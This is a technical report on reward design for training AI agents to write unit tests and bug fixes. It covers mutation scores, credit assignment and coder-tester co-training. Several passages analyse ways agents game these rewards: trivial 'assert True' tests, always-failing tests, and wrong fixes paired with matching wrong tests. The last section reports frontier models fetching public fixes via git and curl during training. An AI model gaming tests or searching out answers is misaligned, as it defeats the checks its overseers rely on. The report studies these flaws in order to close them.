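Even with perfect labels, a harness usually gives one reward for the agent's whole submission. GRPO turns that reward into an advantage and applies it equally to every token in the rollout. Suppose an agent splits the full test of `ship_fee` into three tests, for orders of 50, 60 and 49.99, and adds `assert True` as a fourth. The suite kills all six mutants, so it probably scores above its group's average. The update then makes all four tests more likely, including `assert True`.

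A reward for the total number of mutants killed never discourages useless tests, because they don't lower the mutation score. *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods* (2022) describes a suite with a perfect mutation score in which two tests killed no mutants. Such tests still take time to run, read and maintain, and each extra test adds a chance of rejecting a correct fix.

### Paying only for new kills

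Zhu and colleagues designed MIST-RL after finding that most extra tests add little. They had CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, produce 20 for each of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval+. The first five tests typically accounted for over 85% of the mutation score of all 20.

MIST-RL therefore pays a test only for mutants that earlier tests missed:

1. The harness takes the tests in order and runs each on the correct program. A test that fails there incurs a penalty.
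2. It runs each passing test on the mutants that are still alive.
3. If the test kills any of them, it earns a reward that grows with the number of new kills, plus a small bonus for specific assertions such as exact comparisons.
4. If it kills none, it loses 0.5 × e^(t/10), where t is its position in the suite. A redundant third test loses about 0.67 and a redundant tenth test about 1.36.
5. The harness adds up the rewards of all K tests and divides the sum by √K.

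As the fourth test of `ship_fee`, `assert True` would lose about 0.75.

MIST-RL prompts the model for a complete test class and scores it after the model has finished, although the paper describes the model as writing one test at a time, with each test depending on the ones before it. The algorithm adds the separate rewards together, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. Training therefore discourages suites with redundant tests, but the update can't single out the redundant tests.

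Zhu and colleagues trained MIST-RL from CodeRM-8B and also compared it with Qwen3-14B, a larger general model. The table gives mutation scores, with the average number of tests in brackets:

| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.5% (7.6) | 58.7% (5.1) | 74.0% (6.1) |
| MBPP+ | 61.1% (6.6) | 66.5% (4.4) | 70.3% (5.2) |
| DS-1000 | 49.1% (7.4) | 53.2% (5.0) | 57.9% (5.8) |

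In one example from HumanEval+, a smaller test catches a bug that a larger one misses. The function checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant omits the rotation by one place. CodeRM-8B tested `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which the mutant still handles correctly, while MIST-RL tested `[2, 1]`, which only the omitted rotation can sort.

On HumanEval+, the mutation score fell from 74.0% to 65.1% when the researchers also gave credit for mutants that earlier tests had killed. When they removed the redundancy penalty from the reward, the score stayed high but the average suite grew from 6.1 tests to 14.2.

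The gain was much smaller when the tests were used to choose between programs. A model wrote ten solutions to each HumanEval+ problem, and one was chosen using the generated tests. The chosen solution was correct for 80 problems (48.8%) with MIST-RL's tests and 75 (45.7%) with CodeRM-8B's. With 20 solutions per problem, the difference was only two problems.

Dividing by √K is supposed to stop long suites from earning more just because they are long, but it can also penalise useful tests. If we count each new kill as one point and ignore the small bonus for specific assertions, the three tests of `ship_fee` earn 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, or about 3.5 after the division. The test of 50 alone earns 4, so the smaller suite would get the higher reward even though it misses two mutants. The paper's algorithm listing leaves out the division, which would give the full suite 6 points against 4, so anyone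 reproducing MIST-RL has to decide which version to follow.

Another weakness is that MIST-RL measures redundancy only by which mutants a test kills. It would penalize the tests in Just and colleagues' study that exposed a real bug without killing any additional mutants.

### Judging the suite and its tests separately

Ockhamareto, from Huang and colleagues, scores the suite as a whole and then adjusts the credit of each test within it. The name combines Ockham's razor with Pareto optimality. The model writes a complete suite in one response, and the harness starts with its quality:

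quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct program + 0.8 × mutation score

It may also add a bonus for conciseness. One suite dominates another if it has at least the same quality with no more tests, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The bonus goes only to suites that no other rollout in the group dominates, and is a flat 0.15 plus up to 0.15 more for having few tests.

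Here is how four suites for `ship_fee` would fare in the same group, if the smallest eligible suite gets the whole size bonus and the largest gets none of it:

| Suite | Tests | Quality | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| 50 and 60 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| 50, 60 and 49.99 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 50, 60, 49.99 and `assert True` | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

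The suite with the useless test comes last and the one with all three useful tests comes first, but that ordering isn't guaranteed. Huang and colleagues prefer their bonus to a fixed penalty per test because the bonus doesn't set an exchange rate between tests and kills, but its size part brings one back. If only two suites are eligible and both pass on the correct program, the larger one earns more only if its mutation score is almost 19 percentage points higher, and many useful tests add less than that.

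Counting tests also rewards combining assertions into one test. The original full test, one function with three assertions, has the same quality as the three separate tests but counts as one, and it would dominate every suite in the table. Developers might prefer the separate tests, because a combined test stops at its first failed assertion without checking the rest.

A worthless test can earn credit too. `assert True` always passes on the correct program, so a suite containing nothing else has a quality of 0.2. On the main benchmark, 27.6% of the smallest untrained model's tests passed and its mutation score was 14.5%, which gives an average quality of about 0.17. Early in training, `assert True` would therefore score higher than the average suite, and it might get the size bonus as well. The trained model didn't settle on such suites, since it kills far more mutants than it did before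 training. Still, the harness could close this gap by giving the 0.2 only for tests that also kill a mutant.

The adjustment for single tests uses the number of mutants that each test is the first to kill:

1. Divide each test's first kills by the total number of mutants. A test that fails on the correct program gets a negative value instead.
2. Subtract the average over the suite's tests.
3. Multiply by 0.5 and add the result to the advantage of every token in that test.

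In the paper's example, three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants respectively, and their offsets are +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The harness has to match tokens to tests, which succeeded for only 67.8% of the rollouts. Training used ordinary GRPO for the rest.

### What Ockhamareto achieved

Huang and colleagues trained on about 10,500 Python functions and evaluated on 2,126 others from UnLeakedTestBench, a collection chosen because its tests don't appear in models' training data. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ockhamareto reached a mutation score of 49.9% with 2.60 tests on average. MIST-RL, which the team rebuilt on the same model, reached 31.3% with 4.67 tests. Ockhamareto's first test alone killed 33.3% of the mutants.

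These figures count only the first five tests of each suite. The complete suites averaged 3.02 tests for Ockhamareto and between 12 and 16 for the other methods, so the limit excluded about 60% of the other methods' tests, and mutants that only those tests killed were not counted as killed. The rebuilt MIST-RL also wrote surprisingly many tests, given that the original averaged five or six on its own benchmarks. This may be because the functions were different, but the redundancy penalty may also have worked less well in the rebuilt version.

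The result on CodeContests is more convincing because the faulty programs are real wrong answers that people submitted to programming competitions. Ockhamareto's tests caught 44.6% of them, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL and 11.6% for the untrained model.

Removing the credit for single tests lowered the mutation score on the main benchmark from 49.9% to 41.2%, and removing the conciseness bonus lowered it to 40.0%. Plain GRPO, which has neither, scored 18.9%. Either part alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement over plain GRPO, although Huang and colleagues call both necessary.

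The gains held at three model sizes:

| Parameters | Mutation score before | Mutation score after | Tests passing on correct code, before | Tests passing on correct code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.5% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| 9 billion | 19.8% | 54.3% | 38.3% | 64.2% |
| 27 billion | 30.5% | 61.0% | 54.6% | 60.1% |

After training, the smallest model killed far more mutants than the largest model did without training. But larger trained models wrote less reliable tests, and about 40% of the largest one's tests didn't pass on correct code. Some of these tests were in suites that didn't run at all. The reward is part of the cause, because one failing test in a suite of three lowers the quality by less than 0.07, which is no more than the suite would lose by missing 8% of the mutants.

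When the tests cover existing behaviour, the harness can run the suite on the working code and delete the tests that fail. A bug-reproduction agent can't filter its tests this way, and in SWT-bench one bad test would make its whole submission fail.

### Credit depends on the order of the tests

When the three tests of `ship_fee` appear in the order 50, 60, 49.99, their first-kill counts are 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves +2, −1 and −1, which Ockhamareto's scaling turns into about +0.17, −0.08 and −0.08. The last two tests get negative offsets although both are necessary. Only the test of 60 catches the mutant that charges large orders for delivery, and only the test of 49.99 catches the one that ships every order free.

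A negative offset does no harm if the suite's advantage outweighs it. But if all eight rollouts submit this suite, its advantage is zero and only the offsets remain, so the update makes the two necessary tests less likely. The paper's own example has the same problem, since the paper calls the second test redundant although it killed two mutants that the first one missed.

The first-kill counts also change with the order:

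| Order of the tests | Credit for 50 | Credit for 60 | Credit for 49.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 49.99 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 60, 49.99, 50 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 49.99, 60, 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues say this is intentional. They want the model to put its strongest tests first because developers tend to run the first few tests most often. This is a reasonable defence of ranking the tests by order, but it doesn't justify discouraging a later test that catches something new.

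The order of the tests can even leave the best one without credit. Wang and colleagues, who made TestDecision, give the example of a function that corrects a computer's processor count and then fills in a missing benchmark score. Test A checks the correction, test B checks the score, and test C checks both. If C comes last, it gets no credit because it adds nothing to A and B, although it could replace them both.

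Dividing the credit for each mutant equally among all the tests that kill it removes the dependence on order:

credit for a test = sum of 1 ÷ (number of tests that kill m), over every mutant m that the test kills

For `ship_fee`, two mutants fall only to the test of 50, one only to the test of 60 and one only to the test of 49.99. The mutant that returns 1 instead of 0 falls to both 50 and 60, and the one with the negated condition falls to all three. The credits are therefore:

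- 50: 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 2.83
- 60: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83
- 49.99: 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33

These are also the averages of the first-kill counts over all six possible orders. Game theorists call such an average the Shapley value and use it to divide a group's winnings among its members. *SHAPFUZZ* (2023) uses it in fuzzing to estimate how much each byte of an input contributes to reaching new code.

Dividing the credit still leaves negative offsets. Subtracting the average of 2 gives +0.83, −0.17 and −0.67, so the two necessary tests are still below zero. Under any rule, some tests fall below the average unless all of them have the same credit. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an agent with divided credit for each assertion, but avoid negative offsets by never subtracting the average. They add a bonus only when the whole rollout already has a positive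 advantage, so no assertion is penalised for catching less than its neighbours.

Divided credit has its own weakness because it rewards duplicate tests. If the agent submits the test of 50 twice, each copy gets 1.58, while the necessary test of 49.99 gets 1.25. First-kill credit gives the second copy nothing.

*Software Entropy* (2026) weighs a test by the mutants that it alone kills. The three tests have weights in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, in any order. But if an agent duplicated the test of 50, both copies would have a weight of zero, although deleting both would let two mutants survive. A sensible combination would be to remove exact duplicates, then divide the credit among the remaining tests and penalize only tests that kill nothing.

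Dividing credit also takes more test runs, since the harness can't stop at the first kill. For `ship_fee`, it takes 18 runs instead of 9. Crediting single assertions is harder still, since a test normally stops at its first failed assertion. The harness has to run each assertion separately to find out which later ones would also have failed.

### How many tests does a function need?

A function that always returns the same number may need only one test, while a tax calculator may need dozens. Huang and colleagues measured how many tests were needed for each of 100 randomly chosen functions. They generated 50 suites per function with each of four models and plotted the highest mutation score against the number of tests. They looked for the knee of the curve, after which extra tests add little.

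The median knee was at three tests, but the knee for individual functions ranged from one to fourteen. Two tests killed over 80% of the mutants in `DecodeSatNum`, while in `calculate_hot_spot_temperature`, tests after the tenth still killed additional mutants. Neither a function's length nor its number of decisions predicted its knee (Kendall's τ was between −0.02 and 0.08).

The knee depends on the suites that the four models happened to write, not only on the function. A better test writer might kill the same mutants with fewer tests. It might also kill mutants that all four models missed, which could move the knee to a larger suite size. The measure also leaves out bugs that don't resemble any mutant.

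Ockhamareto doesn't adapt well to this variation. At least 90% of its suites have three tests or fewer, and none has more than six. It seems to have learned a suite size that suits the typical function, which leaves the few functions that need ten or more tests badly tested. Doubling both bonus weights made this worse. The average suite on the main benchmark shrank from 2.60 tests to 2.31, and the mutation score fell to 47.2%.

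### From single functions to repositories

These experiments give the model a function and have it write the tests in one response. An agent in a repository has to find the relevant code, set up objects and run its tests, and it can revise the tests before submitting. Much of what Ockhamareto's training improved may matter less for such an agent. When it writes tests for working code, it can see which ones fail and fix them, so it doesn't need training to get them right the first time.

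Results on TestGenEval-Lite, the only repository-level benchmark Huang and colleagues used, give some reason for caution. Ockhamareto led MIST-RL in mutation score by 4.7 points there, compared with 18.6 points on single functions. Only 57.6% of Ockhamareto's tests passed on the correct code, compared with 85.0% for MIST-RL. The models wrote each suite in one response, so even these results don't show how an agent would perform.

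Plain GRPO's results on the same benchmark show a flaw in the quality formula. The trained model's tests caught fewer faults than the untrained model's, but the share that passed rose from 46.7% to 76.7%, so average quality still rose from about 0.23 to 0.26.

Assigning credit is also harder in a repository. Ockhamareto finds each test by its `def test_` line and adjusts only that test's tokens. An agent's important step may have come much earlier, when it opened the right file or noticed an odd case in the documentation, and the tokens from that step get no share of the test's credit. The agent may also write a test, run it and rewrite half of it, so the harness needs a rule for which version's tokens to reward. Tests in real projects also often share set-up code, which belongs to no single test.

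Mohsin and colleagues' agent works in repositories, so giving credit for parts of a submission is at least practical. If a team only wants smaller suites, it is easier to let the agent write any number of tests, have the harness record which mutants each one kills, and delete the redundant tests afterwards. This doesn't teach the agent to write fewer tests, but it avoids the risk of teaching it to stop too early, for example before writing the eleventh test that `calculate_hot_spot_temperature` needed.

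## When one agent writes both the fix and the test

In most of the training described so far, the harness has a correct program to run the tests on, but an agent fixing a new bug doesn't. It writes a fix, often writes a test too, and may submit the fix because the test passed. That test is useful only if it would have failed on a wrong fix, which is hard to ensure when the same agent writes both the fix and the test.

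### A wrong fix that passes a wrong test

The customer's issue was that orders of exactly 50 should ship free. Suppose an agent takes the 50 to be the amount on the customer's bill, including the delivery charge. It concludes that goods worth 45 should ship free, changes the condition to `total + 5 >= 50`, and writes this test:

```python
def test_misread():
    assert ship_fee(45) == 0
    assert ship_fee(44) == 5
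```

The test fails on the base state and passes with the agent's fix, so nothing in the run looks wrong. But the shop now gives free delivery on orders that should be charged for it, and the test would fail on the reference fix.

A test can also be correct but miss the same case as the fix. Tao and colleagues give the example of a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may change how the function handles other lists and then test only those. Asking it for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the empty list again.

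In a similar case from one of their runs on Django, the first fix checked the type of a setting only if the setting was non-empty, so an empty list went unchecked. A separate agent had written a test for this case. The test failed, and the repair agent corrected the check.

### Three kinds of independence

People can mean several things when they call a test independent of a fix:

- **Separate context:** the agent that writes the test doesn't see the attempted fix or the reasoning behind it.
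- **Separate write permission:** the agent that writes the fix can't change the test.
- **Independent errors:** a mistake in the fix doesn't make a matching mistake in the test any more likely.

Separate contexts stop the agent writing the test from copying the fix's output into its assertions, and separate write permissions stop the agent writing the fix from weakening the test until the fix passes. The two agents can still make the same error, because both read the same issue and may misread it in the same way. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their system, which has both kinds of separation but uses the same base model for both agents.

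Suppose an agent misreads 20% of issues, and every ambiguous issue has one tempting wrong reading. If one agent uses the same reading to write both the fix and the test, both are wrong on 20% of issues. If two agents with independent errors write them separately, both are wrong on 4%.

Suppose that half the issues are clear and nobody misreads them, while each agent misreads 40% of the rest. Each agent still misreads 20% of issues overall, but both misread the same issue 8% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) even if they never communicate, so separating them helps only partly.

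### The tests that agents write unprompted

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined how six models behaved on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The prompt recommended testing edge cases but did not require the models to write test files. The last two columns below are averages over solved issues for which the model wrote a test file.

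| Model | Issues with a new test file | Issues solved | Assertions | Statements printing a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

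GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many issues as the top models. The other models used their test files mainly to observe what the program did, printing roughly three to seven values for every assertion. More than half of their assertions required an exact value, so the typical assertion wasn't especially weak. But a printed value helps only if the agent notices that it is wrong. For example, an agent that mistakenly thinks orders of 45 ship free will accept a printed shipping charge of 0.

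Comparing different models says little about whether the tests themselves help, so the study also changed the instructions. It told two models to write new test files and two others not to:

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

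None of these differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote tests on 93% more of the issues, but its total number of solved issues did not change because it solved 27 new ones and no longer solved 27 others. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek used 33% fewer.

The tests may still have helped. Both models that had to stop writing them solved slightly fewer issues. Together they lost 113 issues and gained 91, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or check things with short commands, and the two models gave up test files on only about 70% of issues. Unprompted tests seem to make little difference to the number of issues solved, and they use a lot of tokens.

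### Running a test with and without the fix

Telling an agent to check its work more carefully doesn't seem to help much either. Mohsin and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services and Stanford, had an agent submit a patch and then audit it up to three times, with instructions to assume the patch was wrong and act as a hostile reviewer. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The agent solved 36.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with this procedure and 37.8% in a single attempt without audits, which took less than a quarter of the steps.

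They had more success with a mechanical check. The harness runs the agent's test on the patched code, then removes the patch and runs the test again. If the test passes both times, it never exercised the bug, so the patch scores zero and the search abandons that part of the code. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch scores at least 1.0 and the search can stop. The score rises to 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the agent's test runs the changed lines.

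With this check, a search over up to eight combinations of location and repair approach solved 52.8% of issues. Eight ordinary attempts solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. When the researchers omitted the run without the patch, the search solved 47.4%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on comparing runs with and without the patch.

The check resembles the fail-to-pass rule, but the agent's own patch takes the place of the reference fix. That is a big difference if the patch is wrong. Here are four tests on the misread fix, `total + 5 >= 50`:

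| Test | Without the patch | With the misread patch | With the reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | passes | passes | passes |
| Misread | fails | passes | fails |
| One-case | fails | passes | passes |
| Full | fails | fails | passes |

The check catches the empty test. The misread test passes the check, which shows only that the patch changed the tested behaviour, not that the new behaviour is right. The one-case test also passes the check. Only the full test rejects the patch, because it requires a delivery charge on an order of 49.99.

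### A reward for the pair

Mohsin and colleagues next trained the agent to write better fixes and tests. They used 230 of the 500 issues for training and kept the other 270 for evaluation. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, first learned by imitation from 5,061 examples, with more weight on successful repairs, varied searches and short runs. Then came reinforcement learning:

1. The agent makes six attempts at each issue, and each attempt produces a patch and a test.
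2. The harness makes broken variants of each patch, some by fixed rules and some with a separate language model. If the test misses any, the agent sees them and can revise its patch or test, for up to three rounds.
3. Out of the agent's sight, the harness runs the official tests on the variants and on the patches from the other five attempts. It keeps the ones that fail as negatives, meaning programs that a good test should reject.
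4. It runs the agent's test on the negatives. A negative counts as detected only if an assertion fails, so a crash earns nothing.

Checking the variants against the official tests matters because a change to a wrong patch might accidentally repair it. The patches from other attempts matter because they contain mistakes the agent really makes. The reward for the test is:

verification = share of negatives detected + 0.5 if the test detects them all + agreement

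Agreement compares the test's result on the agent's own patch with the official result. It is 0 if the two match, −0.5 for a false acceptance, where the test passes a patch that the official tests fail, and −0.25 for a false rejection, where the test fails a patch that the official tests pass. Verification therefore ranges from −0.5 to 1.5.

The full reward also covers the patch:

reward = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

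The Correct term is 1 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. The edit term depends on where the agent made its changes, and the process term rewards reproducing the bug before editing. Both range from 0 to 1.

With these weights, a correct patch always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, even if the wrong one comes with a better test. A wrong patch can earn at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1. A correct patch earns at least 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and in fact at least 2.75, because the false-acceptance penalty applies only to wrong patches.

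Suppose the negatives are two of the wrong patches from before, `total == 50` and `total > 49`. Leaving out the edit and process terms, the rewards would be:

| Patch | Test | Detection and bonus | Agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Full | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Correct | Calls the function, then `assert False` | 1.5 | −0.25 | 4.25 |
| Correct | Empty | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Misread | Full | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
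| Misread | Misread | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Misread | Empty | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The misread test loses 0.5 for approving the misread patch but still earns 1.0 for rejecting both negatives. It rejects them for the wrong reason, because they charge for delivery on an order of 45, as the correct program does. The misread patch and test score badly only when compared with an attempt that has a correct patch.

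If no attempt in the group has a correct patch, the misread pair may have the highest reward. For example, if the other five attempts have wrong patches and empty tests, the misread pair gets an advantage of about +2.24, and the update makes both the wrong test and the wrong patch more likely.

The second row shows another weakness, which is that an always-failing test can outscore a sound one. `assert False` brings the total to 4.25, while a sound test that detected one of the two negatives would bring it to only 3.5. Mohsin and colleagues say that the penalty for false rejection stops an always-failing test from looking good, but the penalty is only 0.25, compared with the 1.5 available for detecting every negative. Under the usual definition of a kill, a test must pass on a correct program before its detections count. The published formula lacks this requirement, and adding it would remove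 the problem. The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited the weakness, since its tests accept most correct patches.

### What the training changed

The first row of this table covers the 270 held-out issues. The two rows on repairs come from running each model's tests on the same set of correct and wrong patches.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
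| Issues solved on the first attempt | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Precision of the tests | 23.5% | 26.8% | 41.7% |
| Wrong repairs rejected | 70.0% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct repairs accepted | 68.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Assertions in the median test | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Tests that reject 87.4% of wrong repairs can still have a precision of only 41.7% if most patches are wrong. If 10 out of 100 patches were correct, the tests would accept 8 of them and about 11 of the 90 wrong ones, so roughly 42% of the accepted patches would be correct.

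The last row is harder to reconcile with the others. At least half of the untrained model's tests contained no assertions, and a test without assertions can reject a patch only by crashing. The model's tests rejected 70% of the wrong repairs, but some of those rejections may therefore have been accidental.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved by 7.8 points, or about 21 of 270 issues. Rewarding only correct patches accounted for 4.4 of those points, the verification reward added 1.1, and dividing credit among assertions added the other 2.3. The last two gains are about three and six issues, so the evidence that better tests led to more solved issues is fairly thin. There is stronger evidence that the tests themselves improved. Rewarding only correct patches raised precision to 28.5%, and adding the verification reward raised it to 38.4%.

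Not counting crashes as detections also helped. When the researchers counted them, the agent solved 39.6% of issues and precision fell to 33.0%. A broken variant can crash for many reasons, so a crash is weak evidence of the assertions' quality. In bug reproduction, however, the crash may be the bug that the user reported.

The 87.4% probably overstates how well the tests would do in practice. In a separate comparison by type of error, the trained agent's tests rejected 91% of variants made with familiar rules, 84% of those made with unfamiliar rules, and 79% of those written by a language model not used in training. They rejected 74% of natural mistakes, which are wrong repairs by other systems trying to fix the bug. That is still 12 points better than after imitation alone.

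The researchers had used all 500 issues, including the 270 held-out ones, to diagnose the agent's weaknesses and design the method, so the results may overstate how well it works. The gain still carried over to SWE-bench Pro, where reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved from 15.7% to 20.2%. The precision of the tests rose much less there than on the held-out issues, from 21.0% to 24.7%.

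### Training a coder and a tester together

Other researchers have trained test writers alongside programmers on short competition-style problems. A test in this setting is an input with its expected output.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* presents CURE, which trains one model in both roles. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the harness runs every program on every test. Trusted tests that came with the problem decide which programs are correct. A generated test then earns its reward as follows:

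- If every correct program passes it, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The second rule directly penalises agreement between wrong code and wrong tests. Suppose the three programs for `ship_fee` are the reference fix, `total > 49` and the misread version. The full test earns +2, while the misread test earns −1 because it rejects the reference fix and accepts the misread version. The empty test earns 0.

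The paper derives this reward from a way of choosing between programs, which is to pick the one that passes the most generated tests. More tests make the choice between a correct program and a wrong one more reliable only if this quantity is positive:

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Here p_u is the chance that a generated test is correct, p₀₁ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Each test either passes only the correct program, passes only the wrong one, or gives both the same result, and μ is the correct program's average lead per test.

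If 60% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, then μ = 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. But if the coder and tester make matching mistakes so often that wrong programs pass 90% of the wrong tests, μ falls to zero. Above 90%, adding tests makes the choice of program worse. The proof also assumes that the tests are independent, so 16 tests that share one misreading provide far less evidence than 16 independent ones.

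Training improved test accuracy by an average of 37.8 points and program accuracy by 5.3 points. Choosing among 16 programs using 16 generated tests gained 9.0 points. The full reward also reduced how often wrong programs passed wrong tests (p₀₀). In a shorter experiment, this rate was 9.1% with the full reward and 14.7% when a test was rewarded merely for passing every correct program.

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train two separate models against each other. Their method, UTRL, needs a correct program for each problem but no trusted tests. The models take turns:

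1. The tester writes a set of tests, and the harness discards any that the correct program fails.
2. The coder writes several programs. The tester's main reward is the share of these that fail at least one remaining test.
3. The coder then trains on the share of the remaining tests that its program passes.

In the paper's example, three of five tests are valid, and they catch four of six programs, so the reward is 0.67. The tester also earns a smaller reward for the share of its tests that are valid. If it writes fewer tests than a set minimum, the harness divides the number of valid tests by that minimum instead. With a minimum of ten, a single trivial test would earn 0.1 rather than 1. As the coder improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the tester has to find harder cases.

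Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests, then used the tests to choose among programs. The trained model's tests improved accuracy 3.1 times as much as the untrained model's did, and they were also better than GPT-4.1's. A coder trained on the Qwen model's tests did about as well as one trained on trusted tests.

However, UTRL doesn't separately check whether the coder's programs are wrong, so an over-strict test that the reference program passes earns a reward whenever it rejects another correct program. This may be rare in programming competitions, but it would matter more in repositories. *ATGen* (2025) is safer because it checks expected outputs with a correct program and uses human-written tests to confirm that the coder's programs are wrong.

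### What happens without an anchor

Each of these methods uses a reference that the models can't change: trusted tests in CURE, a correct program in UTRL, and the official tests in Mohsin and colleagues' method. CURE still needs a reference, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out, even though CURE's paper emphasises that the method needs no correct code.

Without an independent check on correctness, a coder and tester could both earn full rewards by agreeing that orders of 45 ship free, or by agreeing on tests so easy that any program passes. Making them opponents wouldn't solve the problem, because the tester could then win by writing a test that requires something absurd, such as a delivery charge of 7. A majority vote among programs and tests wouldn't help if most of them were based on a misreading of the issue.

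In one of CURE's experiments, tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model served as the reward for training a larger coder, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. But the tester had already learned from trusted tests and wasn't trained together with the new coder, so the experiment doesn't show that an anchor is unnecessary. The paper proposes training without any labelled data as future work. None of these studies reports removing the anchor and measuring how quickly a coder and tester drift away from correct code and tests.

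### Joint or separate training?

In joint training, the coder keeps supplying the tester with realistic mistakes. Learning to write code also doesn't seem to be enough to learn to write tests. In the CURE experiment, training only the coder didn't improve the accuracy of its tests. Mohsin and colleagues similarly found that rewarding only correct patches improved the tests much less than rewarding the tests as well.

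These results show that tests need their own reward, but the same model needn't learn both jobs. To separate the two contributions, Mohsin and colleagues combined trained and untrained versions of the agent:

| Writes the fix | Writes the tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 31.9% |
| Untrained | Trained | 36.5% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 43.0% |

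Better tests added about 4.5 points, whichever agent wrote the fix. The gains from the two trained roles were additive, with no sign that the roles worked especially well together, although the uncertainty was about 2.5 points either way. This is mildly encouraging for training the roles separately, as Tao and colleagues did successfully with their test and repair agents.

A joint reward also has to trade off fixing against testing. When Mohsin and colleagues gave less weight to correct patches, the precision of the tests rose from 41.7% to 43.2%, but the share of issues solved fell from 43.0% to 38.9%. Using separate agents avoids this compromise but requires training and running two of them. No study in this report compares the two approaches with the same model, data and amount of compute.

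However the agent was trained, it makes sense to separate test writing from repair when it works without official tests to correct it. One session can write the test before any fix exists, and the harness can then stop the repair session from changing it. Using a different model for the test might further reduce the chance that the test and the fix share a misreading, but the evidence for this is weak. The 87.4% rejection rate doesn't show whether it would, because it was measured on a fixed collection of patches from several systems, not on each agent's own wrong patches.

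A simple, direct measurement would take an agent's wrong fixes and run three tests on each: one written in the same session as the fix, one written in a fresh session with the same model, and one written by a different model of similar skill. If the fresh session's tests accept fewer wrong fixes than the same session's, separate context helps. If the other model's tests accept fewer still, the first model has blind spots that a fresh session doesn't remove. Researchers would also need to run the tests on correct fixes, because a test that rejects everything would otherwise look the most independent.

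## What the test harness must rule out

Every reward so far assumes that a test passes or fails because of what the code does. An agent can break this assumption by finding the fix, by writing a test that identifies the fixed version without running it, or by changing the files that the harness grades. It can also fail by accident, for instance when a test gives random results or the sandbox runs out of memory.

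### Finding the answer

Most training tasks come from old bugs in public projects, so the fix and the developers' tests are usually online. In July 2026, Scale Labs reported that frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up fixes in the projects' public repositories, using `git` and `curl`, a program that downloads files from the web. When the local commits didn't help, the models sometimes read the source files of packages, which can reveal the fix if they contain a newer copy of the code. Scale Labs updated the dataset to prevent these lookups but didn't explain how in its announcement.

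In Mündler and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gained little from reading the fix, but an agent with a shell can also apply the fix and revise its test until the test is fail-to-pass (F→P), or copy the developers' test. A copied test may be excellent, but rewarding it teaches the agent to search for answers, which won't help with a new bug.

Tao and colleagues disable network access during evaluation and tell the test agent not to look at the project's history. The agent may run `git status` and a plain `git diff`, but not `git log`, `git show` or a comparison with another commit. If it ignores the instruction, it can still read any later commits left in the repository, so it is safer to delete them and to check the installed packages for newer copies of the project.

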